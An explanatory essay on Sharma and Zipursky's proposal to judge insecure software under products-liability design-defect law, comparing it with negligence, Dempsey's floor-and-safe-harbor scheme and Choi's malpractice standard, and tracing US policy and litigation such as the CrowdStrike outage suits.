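# Sharma and Zipursky's product-defect approach to insecure software and its use as a model for AI liability

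## Why software makers rarely pay for security failures

In October 2023 the law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky proposed that the United States treat insecure software much as it treats an unsafe car or ladder. If a hacker got in through a flaw in a program, a court would ask whether the program's design was defective, not whether the company that wrote it had been careless. They argued for this "defect model" in *Who's Afraid of Products Liability?*, an essay for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

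Sharma and Zipursky both teach law at Fordham University in New York. Sharma specializes in cybersecurity law, and Zipursky in the theory of tort law, the branch of law under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Zipursky's best-known work, written with John Goldberg of Harvard, is the "civil recourse" theory. Under this theory, the point of tort law is to let people who have been wronged hold the wrongdoer to account, not simply to keep down the total cost of accidents.

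### What a plaintiff has to prove

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case. Congress can override it by statute, so supporters of a software liability proposal can take it to Congress instead of waiting for courts in fifty states to act.

Most accident suits are for negligence, which is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Judges decide whether a duty exists, often for a whole class of cases at once, and juries ordinarily decide whether the defendant was careful enough.

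Products liability is the part of tort law that makes sellers pay for the harm their defective products cause. The plaintiff must show that the defendant was in the business of selling the product, that the product was defective when the defendant sold it, and that the defect caused the harm. For a long time only the direct buyer could sue, so someone who bought a car from a dealer had no claim against the factory. Courts dropped that restriction during the twentieth century.

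Lawyers sort product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, as when a soda bottle leaves the plant with a hairline crack and bursts in a customer's hand. The seller has to pay even if it inspected its bottles as carefully as anyone could. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, and therefore in every copy, that makes the product not reasonably safe. A space heater with no switch to cut the power when it tips over might have one. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction. A drain cleaner that gives off poisonous gas on contact with bleach has one if its label doesn't mention bleach. Every copy of a program contains the same code, so a security flaw most resembles a design defect, and most of the argument about software concerns that kind.

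The most influential definition of a design defect comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose Restatements summarize state law but bind a court only once it adopts them. Under Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, a design is defective if the seller, or someone earlier in the chain of distribution, could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the omission of that design "renders the product not reasonably safe". The owner of a burned house would therefore bring evidence that a tip-over switch was available for the heater, would have prevented the fire, and would have added little to the price. Lawyers call weighing the risk a safer design would remove against its cost the risk-utility test.

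Some states instead use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff need not produce an alternative design. California allows either test if jurors can tell from everyday experience what to expect of the product. Keating (2024) points out in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?* that each of the fifty states makes its own common law, and that a Restatement changes the law a little just by tidying it up. Congress would have to choose among these tests if it wrote the defect model into a statute.

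According to Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025), a New York University Law Review critique of the main reform proposals, a court hearing a negligence suit over a hack would examine the developer's process. It would ask whether the company made a reasonable effort to catch foreseeable flaws, given the customs of the profession and the risks of that particular software. In a products liability suit, the court would examine the code and ask whether a reasonable alternative design without the flaw would have prevented the harm. Sharma and Zipursky favor products liability because it gives better incentives for security, handles complex legal issues better, and helps close the gap between what the industry knows and what a court knows, according to the summary in *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), a page from the Strauss Center, the Texas research center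 where Sharma was then a fellow.

### Where software makers pay, and where they do not

Makers do face tort suits when their code injures someone, and Musser gives three examples. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), in Washington State, a software flaw made a heart monitor malfunction and burn a patient's heart. *General Motors v. Johnston* (1992), in Alabama, concerned a computer chip in a truck's fuel system that made the truck stall in an intersection. In *Graves v. CAS Medical Systems* (2012), in South Carolina, the plaintiffs blamed faulty software for a baby monitor's failed alarm and a child's death. They lost because their expert evidence on the software was inadequate, but the court accepted that a design-defect claim with better evidence would have been appropriate. In each case the code was part of a physical device, and courts have seldom let suits over code go ahead without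 a link to a physical device.

Most software cannot physically injure anyone, but it can expose or erase records or halt a business. Its makers almost never pay for these losses. "Software manufacturers most often face little to no accountability under the law," Sharma and Zipursky wrote, in a line Musser quotes.

Suppose a dental practice keeps its appointments in a program with a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit to expose, alter or block access to data or systems. (Vulnerabilities are a subset of bugs, which are errors that make software behave in an unintended way. For example, a bug in a search box is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to extract records from the database, but not if it only produces an error message.) A criminal gang breaks in, encrypts the appointment book and demands a ransom. The practice closes for two weeks. No one is physically hurt and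 no equipment breaks. The dentists sue the software company and face two barriers.

One reason is the economic loss rule, under which tort law generally gives no recovery for unintentionally caused financial loss without injury to a person or to other property. Lost bookings, ransom payments and consultants' fees are all financial losses, so in many states a judge would dismiss the claim without examining the code. The rule varies by state. After a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court in Minnesota reviewed the law of eleven states and concluded that in six of them the rule did not, on its face, bar the plaintiffs' claims. But Target was sued as a holder of data rather than as a software maker.

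The other barrier is the liability waiver, a license term that disclaims or limits a software maker's duty to pay for harm. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found in a 2007 study that such terms are common in standard software licenses, and courts routinely enforce them even when the customer had no chance to bargain. The dentists accepted one when somebody in the office clicked "I agree". The waiver does not bind their patients, who never agreed to it, but patients who sue over the exposure of their records still face the economic loss rule.

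Musser observes that both barriers are limits on duty. Reformers have spent most of their effort on defining good security practice, but no definition of careful programming, or of a defective program, helps the dentists if the software company owes them no duty. Sharma and Zipursky want Congress to remove the barriers. By Musser's account, their legislation would relax the economic loss rule, stipulate that software is a product, and make liability waivers unenforceable. Musser complains that they, like other leading advocates, simply assert these changes and say little about what limits should replace the old ones. This criticism is surprising in Zipursky's case, because in 2001 he and Goldberg criticized a draft of the Third Restatement for treating limits on duty as exceptional, when in their view duty was a required element of every tort claim.

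Other bodies of law fill only part of the gap. A customer can sue for breach of contract if the maker expressly promised that the software was secure, but very few makers do. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have penalized companies for poor security after well-known incidents, but those penalties do not compensate the people who lost money. The agencies' authority is also uncertain. In the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, a federal court held in 2024 that the agency could sue over misleading statements about security, but rejected its claim that existing statutes impose cybersecurity requirements as such.

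### The 2023 Strategy and what became of it

Legal scholars have called for reform since at least the late 1970s, but the federal government came to the subject much later. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to draw up a national strategy against cyber threats, proposed a law making the companies that assemble finished software and hardware liable for damage from "known and unpatched vulnerabilities". Congress did not pass it, but the Biden administration took up the idea in the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (Dempsey, 2023) described software liability as the subject that no one in cybersecurity policy had previously dared to address.

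The administration complained that too many vendors shipped products with insecure default settings or known vulnerabilities and used their market position to disclaim all liability by contract. It said it would work with Congress on legislation to stop makers with market power from disclaiming liability this way and to set higher standards of care for software in specific high-risk uses. It also promised a safe harbor, which would shield makers from liability if they followed specified practices. Responsibility would fall on the companies best able to prevent harm, not on end users or on open-source programmers whose freely available components are used in commercial products.

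Much of this language comes from negligence law. The administration wanted to shift liability onto companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software", and it wrote of a "duty of care". Sharma and Zipursky's essay, published seven months later, in effect argued that the White House had the right goal but was using the wrong part of tort law. Lawfare, which published the essay in a series on secure software design, summarized it as arguing that products liability has the "flexibility and sophistication" to anchor the Strategy's liability portion.

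Industry resisted, with a policy director at BSA, the software makers' trade association, arguing that liability would distract companies from "higher-value activities", according to vtrandy's newsletter essay *Cybersecurity's Original Sin*. The administration kept gathering ideas, and in March 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director invited law professors and think-tank experts to compare approaches. They discussed the standard of care, possible safe harbors and ways to limit the disclaimers in license agreements, according to the White House's *ONCD Aims to Incentivize Secure Coding Practices to Protect All Software Users* (2024). Talks with industry were to come next.

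This had not led to a bill by January 2025, when the office's director, Harry Coker, was about to leave. According to Federal News Network's *WH national cyber director finalizing software liability proposals*, Coker said that detailed options were ready for the next administration and Congress, then told reporters that the recommendations were still being finalized. He also said that some companies wanted a degree of liability because they rely on other firms' software and take the blame when it fails.

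A month into Donald Trump's second term, Dempsey (2025) conceded in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that one would normally presume Biden's call for software liability dead, but argued for smaller steps, such as a rule that the government buy no software with well-understood flaws that have well-understood remedies. Policy has mostly moved the other way. In June 2025, Trump revoked much of a late Biden order that had tightened security requirements for federal contractors. In early 2026, the White House budget office issued a memo on software security. Mackey (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important Secure-by-Design concepts* that the memo could make software makers less accountable.

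The administration's own cyber strategy followed on March 6, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed the effort to shift liability toward software developers among the parts of the 2023 Strategy from which the new one departs. In a passage of the new strategy quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the administration promises to "streamline cyber regulations to reduce compliance burdens, address liability" and bring regulators and industry closer together. "Address liability" is ambiguous, but in a sentence about reducing burdens on business it more likely means protection from lawsuits than exposure to them.

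Protection from liability has been a large part of the debate since. AI systems that are good at finding flaws have greatly increased the number of vulnerabilities found. In *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the most important policy choice seems to be whether to shield companies from liability when they disclose such flaws. In November 2026 the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, attacked a Senate bill on telecommunications security in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, arguing that it would limit the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them.

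In the fall of 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill applies to hacking done by AI, so it would not cover the maker of an ordinary program with a security hole. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law making software companies liable for insecure products.

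## How the defect test would judge insecure software

### Why judge the product

Sharma and Zipursky write, in a passage that Musser quotes, that products liability makes a manufacturer concentrate on "whether the product's design is safe" and not on the steps it has or hasn't taken. The difference matters most for a company that has documented its precautions. A firm might train its programmers every year, hold and document security reviews, and still sell a program in which anyone can open a stranger's file by changing one digit in a web address. The training and reviews would be evidence for the defense in a negligence suit, but in a products liability suit they would have little bearing on whether a safer design was available.

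Sharma and Zipursky worry in particular that a negligence court might forgive preventable harm because the maker "technically crossed the t's and dotted the i's" on an existing cybersecurity framework. The podcast interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024) discusses a leading framework of this kind, published in 2022 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST tells developers to follow all secure coding practices "that are appropriate" but lets them decide which ones are. Jim Dempsey, who lectures at Berkeley's law school, points out that a developer who understates the risks at the outset can then choose weak protections and still comply.

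Negligence law has no general rule that compliance excuses a defendant, so the worry is about how judges and juries behave. Following a technical standard or industry custom is evidence of care, but a plaintiff can still argue that the whole industry was careless. However, jurors who are not programmers might well decide that a defendant was careful enough because it followed every step of a federal framework.

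Courts also have long experience judging designs that no juror could draw up. The plaintiff usually has to propose a specific alternative, so jurors compare two versions of one part and don't need to understand the whole machine. According to Musser, products liability appeals to Sharma and Zipursky partly because it already has this way of examining complex design decisions. But *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* lists complexity among the reasons many commentators have doubted that design-defect principles can work for software. Comparing two versions of one part answers some of that doubt, if the plaintiff can identify a distinct change that the maker could have chosen at the time.

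Sharma and Zipursky blame the present lack of liability on a legal system that "has lagged decades behind the world of cyberspace". The changes they want from Congress, such as an end to liability waivers, would mostly help cases get into court. They would take the defect test itself from the law that courts already apply to other goods, with judges and juries assessing a design "in light of knowable risks and feasible alternatives". Courts would still have to work out what counts as a feasible alternative to a program with a mistake in it.

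### A fixed password and a hidden error

Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a company sells 1 million home routers that all have the same fixed password. Hackers break into 2% of them, or 20,000, and each break-in costs the owner $150. Giving every router its own password would have cost the company $400,000 and cut break-ins to 0.2%, or 2,000. The change would have prevented 18,000 break-ins and saved the owners $2.7 million. (The losses are financial, so assume that Congress has already lifted the economic loss rule.)

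*Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* (Scott 2008) traces the risk-utility test to Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under that formula, a defendant should have taken a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of injury (P) times the size of the loss (L). For the router, B is $400,000, and the expected loss that the precaution would have prevented is 1,000,000 × 0.018 × $150, or $2.7 million. The fixed password fails the test, and would fail it even if each break-in cost only $25. The owners don't need evidence of who at the company chose the password, or why.

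In a variation on this example, every router has its own password, but a programmer forgot to limit the length of an incoming message. Attackers discover the error and use it to take over routers, again causing $2.7 million of losses that correct code would have prevented. An engineer then fixes the code in an afternoon for $1,000. Nobody at the company knew about the error before the attack, and another $5 million of testing would have had a 10% chance of finding it, for an expected saving of $270,000.

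The result depends on whether the court counts the cost of the search. If it compares only the router as sold with the repaired router, spending $1,000 would have saved $2.7 million, and the design fails the test. If it includes the cost of the search, the company would have had to spend $5 million to save an expected $270,000, and the design passes.

Musser argues that this is the usual situation in software. Bugs are often easy to patch once found, and the hard decision for a developer is how much effort to put into looking for them. A court assessing knowable risks and feasible alternatives would largely be deciding how much testing the company should have done before release. Musser calls this "a quintessentially process-based question", and having to answer it would turn the defect test back into negligence.

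Scott observed in 2008 that repairs are cheap, which looked more helpful to plaintiffs in that account than it does here. Removing a vulnerability often means rewriting only a small portion of the code, which suggests that a reasonable alternative will often exist. With hindsight, however, the same could be true of almost any flaw that hackers exploit. Musser cites a 2006 study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter in which the median vulnerability went undiscovered for years, so the presence of a vulnerability is weak evidence of fault. Sharma and Zipursky's use of the word "knowable" also seems to commit them to counting the effort of finding a flaw as well as the cost of repairing it.

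The second calculation is somewhat unfair to the router's owners, because testers look for every error at once. If the software had contained nineteen errors as costly and as hard to find as this one, the $5 million would have paid for itself. But to argue this, an owner would need evidence about the company's whole testing effort, which would make the trial even more like a negligence trial.

The objection also predates the software debate. Scott states that the Third Restatement applies a negligence standard to design defects, and Hand devised his formula for a negligence case. On that view, the two tests were never very different for any product.

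### Where the two tests still differ

The best reply to Musser comes from design-defect theory. The alternative to a faulty program can be a structure that would have blocked or contained errors of that kind wherever they lay, not just the same program without the error. Car makers can't prevent every collision, but since the 1960s courts have held them liable for designs that make the injuries in a collision needlessly severe. In the second router case, an expert might say that the company should have written the message-handling code in a programming language that checks lengths automatically, or isolated that code from the rest of the system. If this would have added $1 million to development costs and stopped the attack, the design fails the defect test regardless of how the company ran its tests, because $1 million is less than $2.7 million.

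It is uncertain how many flaws this reply covers. Steven Lipner, writing in Lawfare in 2024, counted nine design-level weaknesses among the 25 ranked most dangerous by the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that tracks software weaknesses for the US government. He also wrote that design errors are less common than implementation errors, which are mistakes in carrying out a plan. Scott, however, cites a study by Andrew Jacquith that attributed 70% of security weaknesses to design flaws. Lipner and Jacquith may have drawn the line between design and implementation in different places, and a court would also have to decide where to draw it.

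Some vulnerabilities are burdensome to fix even after they are found, and Musser concedes that products liability would differ most from negligence in those cases. Intel, for example, identified a vulnerability in some of its processors that it could fix only with a patch that slowed the devices by up to 50%. Since the company knows about the flaw, a court can weigh speed against security much as it would weigh a guard that makes a saw slower to use.

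Negligence and the defect test would also give different results for some defendants. A maker that followed the NIST framework and recorded the fixed password as an acceptable risk would have a fair chance of persuading a jury that it wasn't negligent, but a poor chance of winning under the defect test. If a retailer imported the fixed-password routers after a competent laboratory had inspected them and missed the problem, a negligence suit against the retailer would fail because it took reasonable care. The retailer would still be liable under the Restatement's definition if someone earlier in the chain of distribution could have adopted the safer design, although many states now protect innocent retailers by statute.

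A plaintiff could try to avoid the question of testing by calling the programmer's slip a manufacturing defect, since the code departs from what the programmer meant to write and sellers are liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were. Musser allows in a footnote that literal mistakes, such as typos, may resemble product malfunctions, where liability seems easier to justify. But Scott found no reported American decision, as of 2008, holding a software vendor strictly liable, and Dempsey says the manufacturing-defect branch doesn't really apply to software. If courts did accept the argument, the router company would owe $2.7 million for an error that no sensible amount of testing was likely to catch. Software companies would in effect be insuring their customers against attack, which even most supporters of liability don't want.

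### Dempsey's floor and safe harbor

Dempsey credits Sharma and Zipursky with recognizing that liability should concern the product, but does not believe that a liability regime can depend on the word "reasonable". Jurors typically answer yes or no and give no reasons, so programmers would learn little from a verdict about what to do next time. Car safety law developed case by case for decades before federal standards arrived, and Dempsey thinks cybersecurity is too urgent to wait that long. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey concludes that warranty, negligence, products liability and certification would all require an answer to the question "How buggy is too buggy?"

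Part of Dempsey's answer is a floor, a list of features that no product may contain. The list would include default passwords and familiar coding errors such as the buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and an attacker uses the excess to insert malicious code. A maker whose product had one of these features would be liable almost automatically for the resulting harm. Dempsey compares this to existing product standards, such as the rule that a lawnmower's blade must stop within three seconds. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would compile the list from MITRE's catalog, which held 934 weaknesses in early 2024. Dempsey expects the list to go out of date slowly, because nearly half of the weaknesses on MITRE's annual list of the worst had been there every year since 2019.

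No list could cover every flaw, so Dempsey would apply the ordinary defect test to the rest, limited by a safe harbor. A maker that had followed sound development practices, such as testing its program with random inputs, would not be liable for flaws that were hard to detect. Dempsey considers the NIST framework too vague to define those practices and wants a government agency to approve something more specific.

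Under this scheme, the owners of the fixed-password routers would win without any argument about B, P and L. The result for the hidden error is odder. Failing to limit the length of incoming data can produce a textbook buffer overflow, so the company would probably be liable under the floor, even though $5 million of testing would have had only a 10% chance of finding the mistake. Robert Thau raised this difficulty in a comment on Schneier on Security's *On Software Liabilities* (2024), arguing that programmers may understand a kind of defect well and still be unable to detect every instance of it. Had the error been of a less familiar kind, the defect test would have applied, and a company with approved testing practices would have avoided liability.

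Dempsey's proposal confines questions about process to a defense, and an agency decides in advance what counts as good process. This makes the proposal somewhat rigid. Musser reports that security practitioners object to fixed lists because even a practice that seems terrible can be reasonable where an attack is unlikely enough. Dempsey reduces the rigidity by imposing liability for a forbidden feature only when an attacker exploits it and someone is harmed.

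### Choi's malpractice standard

Law professor Bryan Choi, whom Musser calls the leading advocate of a malpractice standard, thinks software is too complex for safe harbors or regulatory lists. Choi would have courts judge developers roughly as they judge doctors, by the skill and knowledge that members of the profession normally have in similar circumstances. A plaintiff would try to show that the developer cut corners, and would need an expert to describe what competent developers do, except in the most flagrant cases.

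This suits the hidden error well. If the real question is how much testing was reasonable, a court may as well ask it openly, and an expert can answer by describing how other router companies test their code. The fixed password is harder for Choi, because if most router makers shipped one, an expert could truthfully testify that the practice was normal. Musser answers that professional custom creates only a presumption of reasonableness, which jurors can override in exceptional circumstances. Reformers treat a fixed password as a blunder that any layperson can recognize, so jurors might override the presumption here. Even so, the owners would start at a disadvantage in what ought to be their easiest case. Sharma and Zipursky object to existing security practice because it lets preventable harm go unpunished.

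Choi's approach also requires courts to treat programmers as professionals. Programmers do not need a license, and in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992) a federal court in New Jersey declined to treat them as professionals for this purpose. Choi replies that reliance on professional judgment should matter more than a license. Plaintiffs also usually bring malpractice claims against individuals, but most programmers are salaried employees of large companies. Musser prefers malpractice to products liability as a starting point, but is "deeply skeptical" of Choi's view that individual liability would be workable.

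### If finding flaws becomes cheap

The hidden-error case depends heavily on how much effort it takes to find a mistake, and AI is reducing that effort. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that programmers use in their own products. Claude first had to patch bugs in some of them. Such proofs used to take experts years. Those for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

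The legal consequences described here are an inference from the arithmetic above, not a claim that Anthropic or the legal scholars make. Searching for the router's hidden error is worthwhile if it costs less than $2.7 million multiplied by the chance of finding the error. At a 10% chance, the limit is $270,000. If an AI tool offered a 60% chance for $500,000, the expected saving would be $1.62 million, and a company that hadn't used the tool would struggle to defend itself under the defect test. The same calculation would also count against it in a negligence suit, however, so cheaper testing by itself does not answer Musser's objection to the defect model.

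Proofs could help the defect model more. A company can install a library that comes with a proof in place of an unproven one, and an expert can state the price. The plaintiff could offer that library as the alternative design and leave the company's testing out of the case. But the proof has to cover the right property. One of Anthropic's example proofs rules out crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for inputs up to a set size. A proof like that might have ruled out the hidden error, but it would not have caught the fixed password.

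Timing would also matter, because courts generally judge a design by what was feasible when the seller sold it. A router sold in 2023 would not become defective because of a tool released in 2026. But software companies keep sending out updates, so a statute would have to say whether an update counts as a new sale. The choice between the defect test and Choi's standard would matter most while a tool works well but few companies use it. Under the defect test, a company would be exposed to liability as soon as the tool made a safer design feasible, while under Choi's standard it could usually wait until its competitors had adopted the tool. Attackers can also use AI to look for flaws, which raises the probability of a break-in and therefore the amount a company ought to spend on prevention under any of these tests.

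## Financial loss, intangible code and hackers: the main legal objections

The defect test helps a plaintiff only if a court will hear the case. Sharma and Zipursky want Congress to change the law so that courts will hear such cases. All of their proposed changes have drawn objections, and so has the idea of making a company pay for harm that a hacker inflicts.

### Who could sue for financial loss

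Judges give two reasons for refusing tort compensation for purely financial loss. If the parties are strangers, judges fear unlimited liability. A captain who carelessly knocks out a bridge costs money to every shop and commuter that depends on it, and liability for all those losses could bankrupt even a rich company. If the parties have a contract, judges want the contract to decide who bears the risk. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered supertankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines, which had broken down and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court refused to let the companies recover repair costs and lost income in tort, since commercial buyers can bargain for a warranty.

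The economic loss rule is especially closely tied to products liability. According to Sharkey, in *The Remains of the Citadel (Economic Loss Rule in Products Cases)*, it emerged in full force in the mid-1960s, at the same time as strict liability for defective products, as a "levee" against potentially limitless claims. Florida's highest court held in 2013 that the rule applies only in products liability cases. If Congress declared software a product without also relaxing the rule, some Florida plaintiffs could therefore be worse off than if they had sued for negligence. The defect model depends on relaxing the rule, but by Musser's account Sharma and Zipursky do not specify how far.

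On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Musser puts the losses at about $10 billion. That is only about $1,250 per computer, but more than three times CrowdStrike's revenue of about $3.06 billion in its previous fiscal year.

*The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) identifies three features of the industry that make such losses hard for tort law to handle. First, every customer runs the same code, so a flaw can affect all of them at once, whereas a badly designed car causes crashes one at a time over years. Second, the losses spread to people who never dealt with the software company, such as passengers on canceled flights. Third, the market is so concentrated that bankrupting one company could leave its customers more exposed to attack. Four companies hold more than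 half of the market for software that protects individual computers, and CrowdStrike alone holds 20%.

Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. It alleged that CrowdStrike had released the update without minimal testing and without trying it on a few machines first, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025 a judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. The judge noted Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error, as reported in The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge threw out the products liability claim, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. (That article also lists fraud among the dismissed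 claims, but The Star reports that a narrowed fraud claim survived.)

So the best-known suit over a software failure went forward on claims about the company's conduct, while the product theory failed at the first stage. The surviving claims may be worth little, since CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Georgia law would limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of the $500 million at stake. United Airlines may have recovered more without a trial. Its cyber insurer told a federal court that third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

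Passengers did worse than Delta. A federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed in May 2026 without giving reasons. This obstacle is separate from the economic loss rule. Because the Act displaces only state law, Congress could reopen the courts to such passengers through a federal software statute.

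Musser would let people sue for financial loss only if they had a contract with the software maker or a relationship close to one. The second group would be narrow, including for example the known beneficiaries of custom software. Musser models the limit on *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), in which a tenant fell on dark stairs during a New York blackout. The state's highest court held that the electric company owed a duty only to those who had contracted with it for the power, and the landlord had contracted for the power to the stairs. The limit would also protect open-source programmers, who have no paying customers.

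The dental practice in the earlier example could sue under this limit, but its patients could not. Musser replies that a breached business usually loses far more than any one of its customers, so its suit would still deter careless programming. This addresses deterrence but leaves the patients uncompensated, and Zipursky's civil recourse theory gives him particular reason to be concerned about that. But the theory also requires a wrong to the plaintiff in particular, so it fits a limit based on relationships better than a cap on damages.

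Musser derives the limit from malpractice law, where clients can sue for financial loss because they can't judge a professional's work for themselves. But the limit doesn't require a court to judge conduct. Congress could keep the defect test and let licensed users recover financial losses whenever a program's design was defective. This would only partly repair the largest gap in the essay's proposal, since Musser concedes that a company with millions of customers could still face a ruinous judgment.

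Congress would also have to specify which losses are recoverable. In 2021 researchers found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free component then used on as many as 93% of cloud servers, and one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Musser points out that such costs arise whether or not a hacker exploits the vulnerability. They resemble the cost of repairing a product, which buyers ordinarily bear themselves.

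### Capping the bill

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose 2020 recommendation started the federal debate, proposed limiting how much plaintiffs could recover rather than who could sue. Its draft law allowed recovery for physical harm and for financial losses above $75,000, up to 15% of the maker's annual revenue. A maker could avoid liability by releasing a patch within ninety days of learning about a vulnerability. The threshold would exclude the owners of the hacked routers in the earlier example, who lost $150 each, unless they could combine their losses.

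The cap is ambiguous, as Musser notes. If it applies to each plaintiff separately, it hardly limits anything. Some 425 of the Fortune 500 companies used the software of SolarWinds, which hackers compromised in 2020, and 425 suits at 15% each come to 6,375% of annual revenue. If it applies to all plaintiffs together, the first to win a judgment could take everything. For CrowdStrike, 15% of revenue would have been about $459 million, less than Delta alone is seeking. (The draft would not in fact have applied to the outage, because no one exploited a vulnerability.)

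Musser suggests letting a defendant combine all the suits over a flaw into one mandatory class action, in which a court would divide a fixed share of the company's profits among the victims. This is more promising than the Commission's cap because no one gains by suing first and large customers can't opt out. Many victims would still recover only a fraction of their losses, as they would if the company went bankrupt.

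### Whether code is a product

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Software fits this definition awkwardly, because a customer may download it without receiving any object, or use it through a browser while it runs on the maker's computers. Software used through a browser looks more like a service. This matters because, as *Software Product Liability* (1990) explained, strict liability may apply to those who make products but not to those who provide services.

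Judges also hesitate to impose strict liability for ideas and information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a murder victim's mother sued the foundation behind a risk score that New Jersey courts used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the score was not a product because it was neither tangible property nor anything similar, and because information and recommendations are not products. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), where the plaintiff blamed a crash on the design of the app that Lyft's drivers use, a Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

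The two rulings can be reconciled because a judge used the risk score as advice, whereas the app was a working tool. Most security flaws concern how a tool works, and a login page that admits strangers is more like a broken lock than a bad book. Scott's survey of the cases also found that courts have been willing to call software a good under sales law.

In a passage that Musser quotes, Sharma and Zipursky expect any successful statute to end the dispute by declaring software a product. This is a good answer, because the dispute is over a definition, which Congress can change. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* reports that Congress would probably need to classify software as a product to override the industry's treatment of it as a service. The drafters would still have to specify whether the law covers programs that run only on the maker's servers.

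### Voiding the waivers

*Ace American Insurance v. Accellion* shows how much a waiver can be worth. The insurer had paid a customer's claim after a ransomware attack, including a $2 million ransom, and sued the technology company Accellion to recover about $2.4 million. Accellion argued that its contract limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid, about $42,000. According to Woods's *Software Liability and Insurance* (2024), the parties settled without any payment.

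The software industry argues that customers can negotiate their security terms. Experts interviewed by The Record rejected this because few customers have leverage over a software giant or know enough to make demands. The court in *East River* assumed that buyers can bargain, and a dentist who clicks "I agree" can't. But a bank that negotiates a lower price in return for a limit on damages has made the kind of bargain the court wanted to protect. Sharma and Zipursky's rule, as Musser reports it, would void both agreements. The Biden administration's Strategy was narrower, aiming at software makers with market power. A statute limited to standard terms that the customer could not change would answer the objection better.

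Voiding the customer's own waiver might not be enough, because many software contracts also prevent the customer's insurer from suing the maker after paying a claim. Woods wants Congress to void these clauses too, since insurers have the money, lawyers and data to bring such cases.

### Paying for a hacker's crime

Critics told The Record that it is unfair to punish a company for a flaw that a criminal deliberately exploited, a situation that seldom arises with food or cars. Many judges have taken the same view of other products, rejecting products liability claims over hollow-point bullets that a mass shooter used, fertilizer that terrorists made into a bomb, and Tylenol capsules that a poisoner had tampered with. In the Tylenol case, *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), the court said that making manufacturers absorb the cost of criminal tampering would be "an unprecedented extension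 of the common law".

There are exceptions, mostly for people with a special relationship to the victim. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant. The landlord knew of a series of assaults in the building's common areas but had stopped employing a doorman. Musser argues that software makers resemble landlords in some ways, since only they can fix the code and their customers entrust valuable data to it. But a landlord's duty depends on how foreseeable a particular crime was, and Musser concludes that a court should also ask how foreseeable the hacking was, which would favor negligence over the defect test.

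That conclusion goes too far. The bullets and the fertilizer did what their makers intended, and the Tylenol was sound when it left the factory. A program that lets strangers read private files lacks the security its buyer was entitled to expect, much like a lock that opens with any key, and the intruder's guilt doesn't remove that defect. A court can also consider the likelihood of an attack within the risk-utility test, as in the router example.

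In a 2009 article, Zipursky and Goldberg attacked the Third Restatement's "unfortunate embrace" of liability for negligently enabling another person's wrong. According to Musser, they gathered extensive evidence that courts still resisted such liability. Musser cites the article alongside the 2023 essay as a sign that even supporters of software liability have doubts about enabling torts.

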